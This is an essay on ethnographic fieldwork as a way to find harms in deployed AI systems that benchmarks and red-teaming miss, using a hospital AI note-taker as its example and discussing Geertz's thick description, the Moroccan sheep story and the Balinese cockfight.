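# Ethnographic fieldwork on deployed AI systems as a way to find harms that benchmarks and red-teaming miss

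## What do benchmarks, red-teaming and fieldwork each look at?

In ethnography, a researcher spends a long time among a group of people, watching or joining in what they do, and writes about what it means to them. Anthropologists developed the method in villages, and technology researchers later brought it into workplaces. *Nose to Glass* (2020), a short paper calling for more ethnography inside AI laboratories, traces this workplace research to studies of people and machines in the 1980s. Some researchers now use the method to study deployed AI systems, meaning AI models or products that people already use outside the test environment. They hope to find harms that the usual tests miss.

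Those usual tests mostly take two forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score a system's outputs. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful or forbidden outputs. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that benchmark results influence public policy and decisions about releasing and buying AI products.

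### One note-taker, five ways to study it

Suppose a hospital buys an AI note-taker that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes, which doctors then correct and sign. Evaluators could benchmark it by scoring its drafts against reference notes. Red-teamers could try to trick it into writing something dangerous. In field testing, the hospital could recruit doctors to use it normally on set consultations, without trying to make it fail. In usage-log analysis, analysts could sort records of its use, usually with automatic classifiers. An ethnographer could spend six months on a ward where the doctors use it.

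| Method | What the researchers observe | For how long | Who decides what counts as harm | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | One draft note | A single scoring run | Whoever wrote the reference notes and chose the score | Product A's drafts match the reference notes better than product B's |
| Red-teaming | One provoked output or exchange | Hours or days | The testers, or the authors of the rules they try to break | This failure can happen |
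| Field testing | One person doing one set task | One sitting to several weeks | Annotators, and the testers through questionnaires | This problem turns up about this often when such people do such tasks |
| Usage-log analysis | Recorded conversations or edits, in bulk | Months of records | The analysts who set the categories | This pattern is this common among the system's users |
| Ethnographic fieldwork | A working practice: the people, the note and the ward around it | Months or years | Staff and patients, as the ethnographer understands them | This is how the harm comes about here, and why |

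*ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for AI note-takers, built from 207 role-played visits, each with a transcript and a clinical note. An automatic system drafted the notes, medical experts checked and rewrote them, and annotators marked statements with no basis in the conversation for removal. Evaluators give a transcript to the system being tested, and software measures how closely its note matches the reference note, by shared strings of words or by similarity in meaning. Every product gets the same visits, so their scores can be compared directly. However, *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that evaluators usually treat the clinician's note as complete, though clinicians write tersely. A draft can therefore lose marks for including something true that the clinician left out.

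*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial note-takers on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. It had no reference notes to compare against, so it used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes, and other model calls then tried to refute each candidate error. Under this strict procedure, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one failure. Some failures were alarming, such as the physical examinations that two of the three products recorded for telephone consultations. When the researchers re-reviewed a fifth of the notes with the same model and evidence but a lenient instruction, the share of candidate errors that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A failure rate of this kind depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions, so when a hospital compares two published rates, the difference between them may come from the instructions.

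Red-teamers on the same product might script a consultation in which the doctor orders a drug and then cancels it, to see whether the drug stays in the note. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) presents this kind of stress-testing as a way to reveal possible failures in medical language models before deployment. Red-teaming can be quick. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference workshop where 46 people, in 12 groups that each had at least one clinical expert, spent about two hours testing four general-purpose models and found 32 prompts that drew potentially harmful answers. One participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled "preop" and "postop", and GPT-4o described a significant improvement.

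Unlike most red-teaming, the workshop asked participants to act as well-meaning clinicians rather than attackers. Participants judged for themselves what was harmful. They reported only the bad answers, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 32. When the organisers tried the prompts again two to four months later, many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the model that had first produced them. The exercise does show that competent people asking reasonable questions could get those answers, which may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to add a warning or a second check.

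Field testing looks at how often such failures turn up in regular use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as watching hundreds or even thousands of people use a system under semi-controlled conditions, in several sessions over days or weeks. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues ran a smaller pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covering seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were everyday ones, such as finding out about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal or planning a trip. NIST (2025) told red-teamers to "break" the application's guardrails, whereas field testers were told to chat until they felt they had what they needed and then fill in a questionnaire.

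NIST had two sets of judges, the testers and annotators who read the dialogues afterwards, and they did not always agree. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, the meal planner in field testing scored 3.56 based on the annotators' labels and 2.03 based on the testers' own answers. For the television application, the testers' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58 from the annotators. The two groups answered different questions, so the gaps should be read with caution, but they suggest that a user and an expert reading the transcript can come away with different impressions of the same exchange.

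Field testing differs from fieldwork in that the evaluators choose the people and the tasks, and everyone leaves when the test ends. In a field test at the hospital, the recruited doctors would not have a full waiting room.

Usage logs are recorded during real work, such as in a clinic with a full waiting room. *KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, 2026), written by two people at the note-taker vendor Knowtex, compared the drafts the company's system produced with the notes doctors eventually signed, for more than a million consultations over six months. The paper calls this a benchmark, but it has no fixed set of tasks, so it belongs with usage-log analysis. It measured the fraction of the draft that the doctor kept in the signed note, which was 97.99% overall and ranged from 96.8% in primary care and psychology to 98.9% in nephrology.

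No other method in the table could produce numbers on that scale from ordinary use, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Doctors can sign notes that contain mistakes, as Kang and Zhang grant, and without further figures that the company has withheld, a reader cannot tell whether the text doctors kept was medical substance or boilerplate. Kang and Zhang also propose detecting rubber-stamping by looking for notes that doctors kept almost whole after spending almost no time reviewing them, but they published no review times.

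An ethnographer on the ward would be standing next to the doctor. Over six months she might notice that one doctor signs the day's notes in a batch at the end of the shift, that another has begun to say findings aloud for the software's benefit, and that a nurse has given up on the notes and phones the doctor instead. She would ask them about it. Perhaps the doctor who signs in batches knows the notes go unread and thinks of the signature as a formality, or perhaps he believes that the software has already done the checking. On the log analysts' screen both would look like the same high rate of acceptance. (An account that includes what the signing means to the doctor, as well as the visible act, is what anthropologists call thick description.)

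She would also arrive without a list of harms to check for. The research institute Data & Society says researchers in its *AI on the Ground* programme begin with the settings where people build, buy and use AI, "rather than starting from abstract principles or preset categories of harms". An ethnographer working this way could count the nurse's phone calls as a problem, though no evaluator would have thought to score them. But the approach relies heavily on her judgement, and she could not tell from six months on one ward how many other wards have the same problem.

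Many of the harms an ethnographer would look for are consequences of using a system over time, rather than faults in a single output. Schwartz and colleagues call these second-order effects, and others call them indirect effects. An invented physical examination is a fault in an output, whereas a nurse's loss of trust in the notes is an indirect effect, which could happen even if most of the notes were fine. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar division for misinformation. Evaluators can check a statement's accuracy from the output alone, but they need to study people using the system to learn whether they believe it, and the wider setting to learn how it spreads.

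### From the Trobriand Islands to "ethnographic methods"

The book most associated with anthropologists' shift to living among the people they study is *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (Malinowski, 1922). Bronislaw Malinowski began in 1914 on the south coast of New Guinea, where he visited villages, took a census and wrote down genealogies, but found that all of it "remained dead material". He then camped in a village in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea's eastern end, from May 1915 to May 1916 and again from October 1917 to October 1918. He learned the language well enough to take his notes in it. Meals, quarrels and magical rites took place around him, and by his account people grew so used to him that they stopped changing their behaviour when he was near. His aim was "to grasp the native's point of view, his relation to life". He also wanted ethnographers to keep apart what they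 had seen, what people had told them and what they had inferred, and he printed a dated list of the events he had witnessed himself. Some researchers had lived this way earlier. *Participant Observation as a Data Collection Method* (Kawulich, 2005) mentions Frank Hamilton Cushing, who spent four and a half years with the Zuni people of the American Southwest from about 1879. But Malinowski's account of his method became one of the most cited, and by the 1940s participant observation, fieldwork in which the researcher takes part in the activity studied, was common among anthropologists and sociologists.

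Kawulich notes that "ethnographic methods" has since become an umbrella term that includes interviews and document analysis. In *Problems of Inference and Proof*, Becker (1958) remarked that there was little agreement among sociologists even on what the narrower term "participant observation" referred to. His contemporary Raymond Gold tried to clarify it by defining four roles, from the complete participant, who hides the research from the group, to the complete observer, who watches without the group knowing. For research on AI systems, a coarser scale based on what the researcher had access to is enough.

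Participant observation involves the ethnographer most fully. On the ward, she could hardly treat patients, but she could work shifts as a clerk, filing notes and chasing missing ones, and learn first-hand what problems a bad note causes for the next person. But Kawulich points out that participants usually have to write up the day from memory, and that those who become too absorbed may stop analysing altogether.

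In non-participant observation, the ethnographer watches and records without doing any of the work, for example from a chair in the corner of the consulting room. She can take notes as things happen, and a hospital may agree to this far more readily than to having her work in the filing office. But she will depend more on others to explain what she sees.

A researcher who only interviews the doctors learns what they say they do, which can be very different from what they actually do. Lumen Learning, a publisher of online course texts, retells an example from the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's research on housework. A couple told her that they shared the work equally, with the wife taking the upstairs of the house and the husband the downstairs. When Hochschild visited, she saw that the upstairs held the bedrooms, bathrooms, kitchen, dining room and living room, while the downstairs was a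 storage space and the garage. The couple hadn't exactly lied, but the split was far from equal. Interviews are still the best way to learn about someone's reasons, or about events before the researcher arrived. They also cost little, which may be why so many studies stop there. In 2020 *Nose to Glass* found that qualitative research on how AI practitioners handle responsibility had consisted largely of interviews, and argued for adding participant observation.

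Online traces are the posts, reviews and forum threads that people write about a system. If the hospital's doctors complained about the note-taker on a professional forum, a researcher could collect the threads without meeting any of them. These traces differ from usage logs, which record what people did with the system. Collecting traces is only one part of online ethnography, the study of a community through its online exchanges. A researcher who joins the forum and takes part for months is doing participant observation, even if all of it happens online.

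Many studies mix these grades, so it matters which one produced a given finding. If a doctor says in an interview that he reads every note, that is weak evidence, and a researcher's record of him signing forty notes in five minutes is strong evidence against it.

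## What did Geertz think an ethnographer does?

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) that an ethnographer's real job is to work out what people think they are doing. A record of forty signatures in five minutes, for example, shows how fast the doctor signed but not what he thought he was doing. The book's opening essay, "Thick Description" (pp. 3–30), brought that term into wide use among social scientists. Susen (2024) writes in an anniversary article that the book dominated English-speaking anthropology for at least two decades and had a lasting influence on sociology, history and several other fields.

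Malighetti (2020), in *The Work and Legacy of Clifford Geertz*, describes Geertz's doctoral years at Harvard in the 1950s, in a department that taught him statistics and clinical psychology alongside anthropology and hoped to build a general theory of social action. One of his supervisors, Clyde Kluckhohn, wrote an introduction to anthropology that, by Geertz's count, defined culture in eleven ways in about twenty-seven pages (pp. 4-5). Geertz wanted one definition, so he borrowed an image from the sociologist Max Weber and took culture to be the "webs of significance" that people spin and then hang in. He thought that anyone studying culture should look for meanings rather than laws (p. 5).

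### The twitch, the wink and the camera

Geertz took the phrase "thick description", and the story he used to explain it, from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (pp. 6-7). Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch. The other is winking at a friend, which means he is deliberately sending a particular message to one person, under a code they share, without the rest of the company knowing. A third boy finds the wink clumsy and exaggerates it to amuse his friends. His eyelid moves as the others' did, but he is making fun of someone, and the joke fails if his friends believe he is really winking. If he is unsure of his mimicry and first practises at home in front of a mirror, he is rehearsing rather than twitching, winking or mocking anyone.

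A camera trained on the eyelids would record the same movement all four times, however good the camera was. The four cases differ in whether the boy meant the movement, whom he meant it for, what had happened before and what the people around him would take it to be. A viewer could learn much more from a longer film that showed the friend, the laughter and the mirror, but only if they already knew what winking was.

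The bare report that a boy is "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" is what Ryle called a thin description. A thick description of the boy at the mirror is that he is practising a parody of someone's wink. If the first winker was only pretending, to make onlookers suspect a plot that didn't exist, then the thick descriptions of the parody and the rehearsal have to change too, even though every eyelid moved the same way. Kang and Zhang's figure for how much of the note-taker's text doctors kept is thin in this sense, because it could be the same whether the doctors read every line or none.

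### Cohen's sheep

Geertz granted that Ryle's boys might seem a bit artificial, so he followed them with a passage from his own field notes, printed without introduction (pp. 7-9). The French had just arrived in the highlands of central Morocco. They had put up twenty or so small forts but couldn't guarantee anyone's safety between them. They had also banned the *mezrag*, the local system of trade pacts, though people went on using it. A Jewish trader named Cohen was in an area called Marmusha, with two other Jewish traders visiting to buy goods, when Berbers from another tribe tried to break in. He fired his rifle in the air and they fled. The next night they came back, and one of them, dressed as a woman, knocked and told some story. The visitors persuaded Cohen to open the door, and the robbers killed both visitors. Cohen barricaded himself in the next room, heard the men planning to burn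 him alive, and escaped through a window, swinging a club.

Cohen went up to the fort to have his wounds dressed and told the commandant, Captain Dumari, that he wanted his *'ar*, an indemnity of four or five times the value of the stolen goods. Dumari could not officially approve a claim under a banned pact, and the robbers' tribe was in open rebellion, but he gave permission verbally and added that if Cohen got killed, it was Cohen's problem. Cohen and the sheikh he had the pact with went into rebel country with a small armed party and took the tribe's herds. The tribe rode after them, ready to attack, but held off when they saw who had taken the sheep. They couldn't deny the robbery and the killings, and they didn't want a feud. After long talks, the two sides agreed on five hundred sheep. The horsemen lined up at opposite ends of the plain while Cohen walked out alone among the animals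 and took his time choosing the best.

When he drove the sheep home, the French did not believe his explanation. They accused him of spying for the rebels, put him in prison and took the sheep, which they kept when they eventually let him go. He complained to the colonel in charge of the region, who told him it was not his problem.

A camera on the plain would have recorded men stealing sheep. To Cohen, the raid was a merchant's way of collecting what the pact entitled him to. To the sheikh it was a matter of honour, and he took the pact so seriously that he had once executed seven of his own kinsmen after the theft of a worthless sheepskin from Cohen (p. 12). The robbers' tribe also understood the raid as a claim, which is why they talked instead of shooting. The French, who wanted everyone to know who was now in charge (p. 18), saw a man coming back from enemy country with a flock of sheep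 and an implausible explanation. Geertz speaks of three frames of interpretation, Jewish, Berber and French, and calls their collision a "confusion of tongues" (p. 9). He did not think the frames made the outcome inevitable. Cohen might have chosen not to press his claim, and more tactful French officers might have let him keep the sheep (pp. 18-19).

All this happened in 1912, and someone told it to Geertz in 1968 (p. 9), during a stay in Morocco that Malighetti dates from June of that year to the following April. So the main example in an essay on what ethnographers do is a 56-year-old memory. Geertz doesn't name the teller. In the notes, Cohen imitates the bleating "happily, recalling the image", which suggests that he told the story himself, and the French philosopher Vincent Descombes reads it that way in *A confusion of tongues* (2002). Geertz mentions that Dumari was still alive, in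 retirement in the south of France (p. 19), but gives no version of events from him. Under Malinowski's rule about separating what one saw from what one heard, everything about the raid is hearsay. Geertz was using the story as an illustration and said he was not trying to establish what took place in Morocco (p. 19). Still, the story is so vivid that it is easy to forget nobody has checked it.

### Readings of other people's readings

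Textbooks present ethnography as a set of things to do, such as gaining people's trust, choosing informants, transcribing texts, drawing up genealogies and keeping a diary. Geertz defined it instead by the effort at thick description (p. 6). A researcher could do everything on the list without learning whether a moving eyelid was a wink. Similarly, someone who spent six months on a hospital ward and came back with only counts and timings would have recorded people's behavior without learning what it meant. Geertz still wanted fieldwork to be long, highly participative and "almost obsessively fine-comb" (p. 23).

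He also insisted that meaning is public (p. 12). Many anthropologists at the time located culture in people's minds, and thought that describing it meant writing out the rules people must know to behave acceptably (p. 11). Geertz compared culture to a Beethoven quartet. Musicians need knowledge and skill to play one, but hardly anyone would say that the quartet *is* their knowledge and skill, or the audience's understanding of it. It is music, which anyone in the room can hear. Likewise, a boy can wink only where people already have a custom of winking.

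If Geertz was right about this, ethnographers don't need to read minds. They can learn a lot about what a signature means on a ward from how people treat it, such as whether the next doctor relies on it or who gets blamed when a signed note turns out to be wrong. Susen even says that Geertz mainly wanted to explain the shared system of meanings, rather than what any particular person was trying to convey. But an ethnographer who knows everything about winking still has to watch a particular boy for a while, or ask him, to tell whether he is winking or has a twitch.

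The ethnographer therefore writes down an interpretation of an interpretation, or in Geertz's words, "our own constructions of other people's constructions" (p. 9). In the sheep story, the French formed an idea of what Cohen was up to, and Cohen formed an idea of what the French were thinking. If Cohen was the teller, he had more than half a century to shape it into a good story. Geertz then wrote down what he understood of it. He says that only a native makes first-order interpretations of a culture, while the anthropologist's are second- or third-order (p. 15). He calls the anthropologist's interpretations fictions, in the old sense of things that someone has made, and compares his account of Cohen with *Madame Bovary*. He considers it a difference "of no mean importance" that Cohen existed and Emma Bovary did not, but somebody had to compose both accounts (pp. 15-16).

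Geertz thought readers could tell better accounts from worse ones, but he called this "appraisal" because he found "verification" too strong a word for "so soft a science" (p. 16). He wanted readers to ask whether an account distinguishes winks from twitches, and real winks from mimicked ones. Coherence alone should not persuade them, since there is "nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story" (p. 18). Geertz was suspicious of anthropologists who found perfect order in a culture, and wanted interpretations to stay close to what particular people said and did, and what others did to them.

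Geertz described the work as guessing at meanings, assessing the guesses and drawing conclusions from the better ones (p. 20). He doubted that an ethnographer can normally separate observing, recording and analysing, which the standard description treats as successive steps. An ethnographer who writes "he winked" has already guessed at a meaning, but if she writes only "his eyelid moved" to be safe, she leaves out the meaning she came to study. This is hard to reconcile with Malinowski's rule. A sensible compromise is to record both the movement and the interpretation, and to label each.

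In a footnote on the same page, Geertz said the idea of participant observation had been valuable where it encouraged anthropologists to engage with their informants "as persons rather than as objects". But he thought it had also let some of them forget how peculiar their own position was. An anthropologist who imagines himself to be more than an interested ("in both senses of that word") visitor has succumbed to what Geertz called "our most powerful source of bad faith". For example, an ethnographer working as a ward clerk can leave whenever she likes and will get a publication out of the work, and the other clerks know this even when she forgets it.

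### Studying in villages

Ethnographers usually work in small places, and Geertz thought they had defended this badly. He called it "palpable nonsense" to claim, as some did, that a typical small town was the whole of America in miniature, because a study of a small town finds small-town life (p. 22). He also rejected the idea that remote societies are natural laboratories, since nobody can hold anything constant in them. In his view, anthropologists don't study villages, "they study *in* villages" (p. 22). They go to a place because something happens there that they want to understand, such as what colonial rule does to people's moral expectations. Similarly, a study in one hospital could examine what becomes of a doctor's responsibility when software drafts the record, which is a separate question from how many hospitals have the same problem.

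This is the kind of reasoning doctors use, and Geertz called it generalising within cases instead of across them (p. 26). A doctor who sees a child with a fever and a rash considers the symptoms together and decides that the child has measles. She learned the general idea of measles from other cases, but she is using it to make sense of this child, not to derive a law from many children. Geertz brought general ideas to the sheep raid in the same way. By his own account, he brought the idea of a "confusion of tongues" to Cohen's story, with help from colleagues, students and predecessors, rather than getting it from the story (p. 28). The idea is that conflict can arise when customs that still function are put to unusual uses, as well as when customs break down.

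Geertz compared cultural theory to medical diagnosis. A diagnostician doesn't predict measles, or at most expects that somebody is about to come down with it, and cultural theory doesn't predict anything in the strict sense either (p. 26). He knew that a theory could be fitted to its cases after the fact, like the bull's-eyes a peasant paints around the holes he has already shot in a fence, and he admitted that there was a good deal of such work about, "some of it in prominent places". His safeguard was that a theoretical idea has to keep producing defensible interpretations as new cases turn up (pp. 26-27). This safeguard is weak, as he half concedes in a footnote saying that old theories in anthropology tend less to die than to "go into second editions" (p. 27). The comparison with medicine also makes ethnography look easier to check than it is, since a doctor who suspects measles can order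 a blood test and an ethnographer has no equivalent.

### The witch and the geometer

Malinowski told ethnographers to grasp the native's point of view, but his private diary, which his widow published after his death, was rude about the natives and showed that he had spent much of his time wishing he were somewhere else. The diary embarrassed the profession. Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, thought his colleagues were wrong to argue about Malinowski's character. For Geertz, the interesting question was how Malinowski had learned how the islanders thought if he had no special gift of sympathy.

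Geertz starts from a distinction he took from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut, between experience-near and experience-distant concepts. An experience-near concept is one that a person would use naturally to say what he or his fellows see, feel or think. An experience-distant concept is one that specialists use for their own purposes. "Love" is experience-near, and "object cathexis", the psychoanalysts' term for attaching emotional energy to someone, is experience-distant. The difference is one of degree ("fear" is nearer than "phobia"), and neither kind is better in itself. An ethnographer who uses only near concepts will produce "an ethnography of witchcraft as written by a witch" and fail to see past the local way of talking. One who uses only distant concepts will write about witchcraft like a geometer and miss what it is like to live with it.

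On the ward, a doctor might say that he is "clearing his notes" before going home. A safety researcher might call the same thing automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output when one should have checked it. An ethnographer who reports only the doctor's phrase tells the hospital something it could easily have learned itself. But if she uses only the researcher's term, she may misidentify the cause, because the doctor may not trust the software at all and may just want to go home. Her job is to connect the two descriptions and to notice when they don't fit.

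Geertz's example of a very near concept is the Balinese word *lek*. Translators had usually rendered it as "shame", but he argued that it was closer to stage fright, the fear that someone will botch a public performance and let the private individual show through the role. In his view, the Balinese treated their social positions as parts in a play that never ends. He arrived at this reading of *lek* by moving back and forth between the word and the rest of Balinese life. Each helped him understand the other, much as knowing about baseball helps a person understand what a catcher's mitt is, and vice versa.

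In Morocco, Geertz paid attention to names. Workmates in Fez called one man he knew a Sefroui, after Sefrou, the town where the man lived. In Sefrou, people outside the man's tribe called him a Yazghi, after the tribe, and within the tribe he had three narrower names, depending on how closely related the speaker was. Geertz concluded that men there borrowed their identities from their setting. He could reach this conclusion by listening to what people called each other, without having to imagine himself as a Moroccan.

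Geertz thought that an ethnographer largely cannot perceive what his informants perceive. At best he perceives what they perceive "with", meaning the words, images and customs through which they see things. He wrote that understanding people's inner lives is more like "seeing a joke" than "achieving communion". The comparison is good, but it also shows a difficulty, because an interpretation, like the humor in a remark, is hard to prove to someone who doesn't already see it.

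### Can anyone check a reading?

The anthropologist Paul Shankman (1984), in *The Thick and the Thin*, thought that Geertz's programme failed as science. Public Anthropology's *Current Anthropology 1984*, a set of article summaries by students, quotes his complaint that it "lacks predictability, replicability, verifiability, and law-generating capacity". Geertz had openly given up on laws and strict prediction, so those two charges only restate his position. The charges about replicability and verifiability are more serious. If a second ethnographer can't repeat the work, and nobody can say what evidence would count against an interpretation, then readers have only the author's word and his prose to go on. Geertz's skill as a writer makes this problem worse. Shankman also compared Geertz's account of trance in Bali with more conventional research. According to the same summary, he faulted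 Geertz for looking at trance only from within Balinese culture, when studies across several countries had connected it with matters such as the hierarchy between the sexes. That criticism is fair if the aim is to know why trance occurs in some societies and not others, but it has less force if the aim is to know what was going on in Bali.

Geertz had made much the same complaint eleven years earlier. He wrote that the "besetting sin" of interpretive work is that it tends to escape "systematic modes of assessment" (p. 24). He was describing this fault when he wrote "You either grasp an interpretation or you do not", though the line can look like his creed when it stands alone. Tholen (2017), in *Bridging the gap between research traditions*, puts it in a footnote beside Geertz's own criteria. For a field that calls itself a science, Geertz continued, "this just will not do". He saw no reason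 in principle why people couldn't state and assess a cultural interpretation as explicitly as a physical experiment, but the terms for doing so were, "if not wholly nonexistent, very nearly so".

Geertz did not supply the missing terms. He accepts that ethnographic claims are "essentially contestable" and that the field progresses through "a refinement of debate" more than by reaching agreement (p. 29). But he had no patience with people who took this as permission to write whatever they felt. Borrowing a remark from the economist Robert Solow, he compared their reasoning to saying that surgeons may operate in a sewer because a perfectly sterile environment is impossible (p. 30). The comparison gives ethnographers a good reason to be careful but does not provide a method.

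Tholen finds that none of the criteria usually taken from Geertz can show which of two interpretations is better. Getting close to the people studied isn't enough, because the interpretation is still the researcher's own. Thickness isn't enough either, because two accounts can be equally detailed and still disagree. But Tholen thinks Geertz's practice was better than the method he recommended. In his essay on the Balinese cockfight, Geertz checked two explanations of the betting against his records of fifty-seven matches, and only one fitted. Tholen likens this to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of how scientists choose between theories. The better interpretation explains observations that its rival can't, accounts for whatever the rival got right, and is supported by further evidence.

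The sheep story would not pass this test, because Geertz never compares his interpretation with another. An obvious alternative is that the soldiers in the remote fort understood the trade pact but called the owner of the five hundred sheep a spy because they wanted the animals. Dumari's version, or the fort's records if any survived, might have helped to decide between greed and misunderstanding.

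A test like this needs some facts that both sides accept, and Descombes argues that Geertz made such facts harder to find when he adapted Ryle's idea. Ryle compared descriptions to sandwiches, which get thicker as one adds layers, but a description with many layers is still about one act. For example, an officer can't order a soldier simply to obey. He has to order him to do something, such as lower his arms, and the soldier obeys just by lowering them. So Ryle's thick description always has a thin one inside it, and people who disagree about whether someone winked can at least agree that his eyelid moved. Geertz wrote that ethnographers are interpreting "right down at the factual base" (p. 9). Descombes objects that if the ethnographer's version of the facts is immune to challenge, nothing descriptive remains. Geertz might have replied that he never claimed immunity, and that he too wanted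 anthropologists to attend to behaviour "with some exactness" (p. 17). In practice, an ethnographer can follow Ryle here with little extra work, by recording times and numbers along with meanings.

On the ward, this would help with the doctor who signs the day's notes in a batch, either as a formality or because he trusts the software. Both interpretations are plausible, and a good writer could produce a thick description based on either. But they suggest different behaviour on a day when the software is down and a trainee types the notes. He should sign as fast as usual if the signature is a formality to him, but slow down and read if he has been relying on the software. One such day wouldn't settle it, since he may simply distrust trainees, but an ethnographer who recorded the signing times as well as what he said about them would have evidence that a sceptical colleague could challenge.

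## Did Geertz speak with the people he studied, or for them?

In "Thick Description", Geertz wrote that he wanted "to converse with" the people he studied (p. 13), not to become a native or mimic one, which he thought would appeal only to "romantics or spies". "Speaking with people rather than for them" is a good summary of that aim, but it is a later paraphrase, and the phrase "speaking with" doesn't appear in the essay. The wording is closer to a recommendation that the philosopher Linda Alcoff made in 1991.

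Geertz followed his remark with a line from another philosopher, Stanley Cavell. If speaking for someone else seems "a mysterious process", Cavell suggested, the reason may be that speaking *to* someone "does not seem mysterious enough". In the essay, the line supports the point that people underestimate how hard it is to talk with anyone, "not only with strangers", though out of context it can sound like a warning against speaking for others.

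Geertz also used "converse" broadly, to include "very much more than talk". He described the Moroccan sheep raid as a discourse that people conducted "as much in action as in words" (p. 18). Cohen made his claim by taking the herds, and the robbers' tribe accepted it by paying. In this sense, someone who can follow such an exchange and would know how to answer can converse with the people involved, even if nobody is talking to him.

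Saying that a researcher "spoke with" people can mean that she tried to understand them well enough to hold a conversation, that she printed the conversation so readers can see her questions and their answers, or that she gave them a say over her conclusions.

Geertz clearly wanted to understand the people he studied, but he kept the conclusions for himself. He wrote that anthropologists should describe Berber life in terms of what they imagine Berbers make of it, but that the resulting descriptions are not themselves Berber. "They are anthropological because it is, in fact, anthropologists who profess them" (p. 15). He grants in a footnote that informants often do some of the anthropologist's work by interpreting their own societies, but he doesn't say what should happen when an informant's theory contradicts the anthropologist's. The closest he comes to printing the conversation in this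 essay is Cohen's story, which he gives without any of the questions he asked.

### The cockfight

Critics have most often judged Geertz by his essay about cockfighting in Bali, *Deep play* (1972), which the journal *Dædalus* reprinted in 2005. The essay opens in April 1958, when Geertz and his wife arrived in a village of about five hundred people and could not start a conversation. Nearly everyone acted as though the couple were not there, looking through them or moving away when they came near.

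About ten days later the village held a cockfight in the public square to raise money for a school. Cockfights were mostly illegal, and during the third match a truckload of police arrived with machine guns. The Geertzes ran with everyone else and followed a stranger into his courtyard, where his wife brought out a table, a tablecloth and tea. When a policeman came in and asked what they were doing there, the stranger explained, passionately and accurately, that they were American professors who had come to write a book telling Americans about Bali. He also claimed, falsely, that they had all been drinking tea and discussing culture the whole afternoon.

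By the next morning the village was treating them differently. People asked for the story again and again, imitated the way the Geertzes had run, and wanted to know why they hadn't just shown the police their papers. "In Bali, to be teased is to be accepted," Geertz wrote. This is a good example of what he meant by conversing, and it happened because he had done what his neighbours did.

The rest of the essay tries to explain why Balinese men bet so heavily on cockfights. Each match has one central bet, always at even money, which the two owners put up with help from relatives and friends. Around the ring, spectators shout side bets, never at even money. In the matches Geertz recorded, the central bets ran from 15 to 500 ringgits and averaged 85. A labourer earned about 3 ringgits a day, so the average central bet was roughly a month's wages.

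Geertz argued that a large central bet pushes the owners to find evenly matched birds, which makes the result hard to predict and the match exciting. The favourite won twelve matches and lost eleven when the central bet was above 60 ringgits, and won twenty-one and lost thirteen when it was smaller. These results fit his argument, but the samples are small. He calculated that chance alone would produce an imbalance like the one in the smaller-bet matches about eight times in a hundred.

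"Deep play" was Jeremy Bentham's term for gambling for stakes so high that taking part makes no sense. If a man with a thousand pounds bets five hundred of it at even odds, losing would hurt him more than winning would please him. Bentham thought the law should stop him. Geertz thought the Balinese had a reason to bet this way, because the money in a big cockfight stood for status. A man almost never bet against a relative's bird. If he had ties to both sides, he tended to go off for a cup of coffee to avoid betting. Enemies who had formally stopped speaking bet against each other with something close to mania.

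Yet no fight changed anyone's rank, and over time the serious players' wins and losses roughly evened out. Geertz concluded that the cockfight was something like a work of art, "a story they tell themselves about themselves". In his view, just as English speakers go to *Macbeth* to learn what a man feels when he has gained a kingdom and lost his soul, a Balinese man goes to a cockfight for a "sentimental education" in the rage and envy that his very polite society normally keeps out of sight.

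### Which Balinese?

Vincent Crapanzano, an anthropologist who had also worked in Morocco, attacked Geertz's cockfight essay in *Hermes' Dilemma* (1986) for attributing intentions and experiences to "the Balinese" without saying which Balinese had reported them. After the opening story, the essay stops describing individuals and instead describes what a single collective person feels and learns. Crapanzano thought Geertz had blurred his own point of view with that of an invented Balinese man. He objected that to actual Balinese a cockfight is a cockfight, and that it was Geertz who saw it as a fiction or a metaphor.

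One of the sentences he picked out describes the owner of the winning bird taking the dead loser home to eat, which Geertz says he does with "a mixture of social embarrassment, moral satisfaction, aesthetic disgust, and cannibal joy". Geertz doesn't say there who told him this. Possibly one man admitted to the embarrassment and another to the joy, or perhaps Geertz watched their faces and guessed.

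Crapanzano's charge is too sweeping for the part of the essay about status. Geertz quotes his landlord, who used to moan "I am cock crazy" as he went to tend his birds. He says that almost every Balinese he discussed cockfighting with compared it to playing with fire without getting burned. He also reports that the villagers were aware of the links between betting and rivalry, and could state most of them "in approximately the same terms as I have". If that is right, the status explanation was largely theirs.

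Readers have to take Geertz's word for seventeen claims about betting. He says he will "simply pronounce" them to be facts, to avoid a long ethnographic description, though he says he has plenty of examples, statements and numbers to support them. So he had the villagers' statements and left most of them out. He doesn't name the landlord. One villager he does name, Pan Loh, comes up because other men would remember for years that they had beaten his finest cock. *Deeper Play* (2015), a later article on a Balinese temple ritual, finds very little particular description in Geertz's essay after its first few pages, although people often hold the essay up as a model of fieldwork.

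The charge is much more damaging to Geertz's comparison of the cockfight with *Macbeth*. He doesn't report any Balinese saying that they went to cockfights to learn about their own rage. He argues that money matters less in deep play than what it stands for, but remarks of the Balinese that "naturally they do not formulate it in so many words". He also calls the cockfight a story the Balinese tell themselves about themselves, but this could only be true of the men. Cockfighting was unusual in Bali for excluding women entirely, and Geertz mentions in a footnote that they did not even watch.

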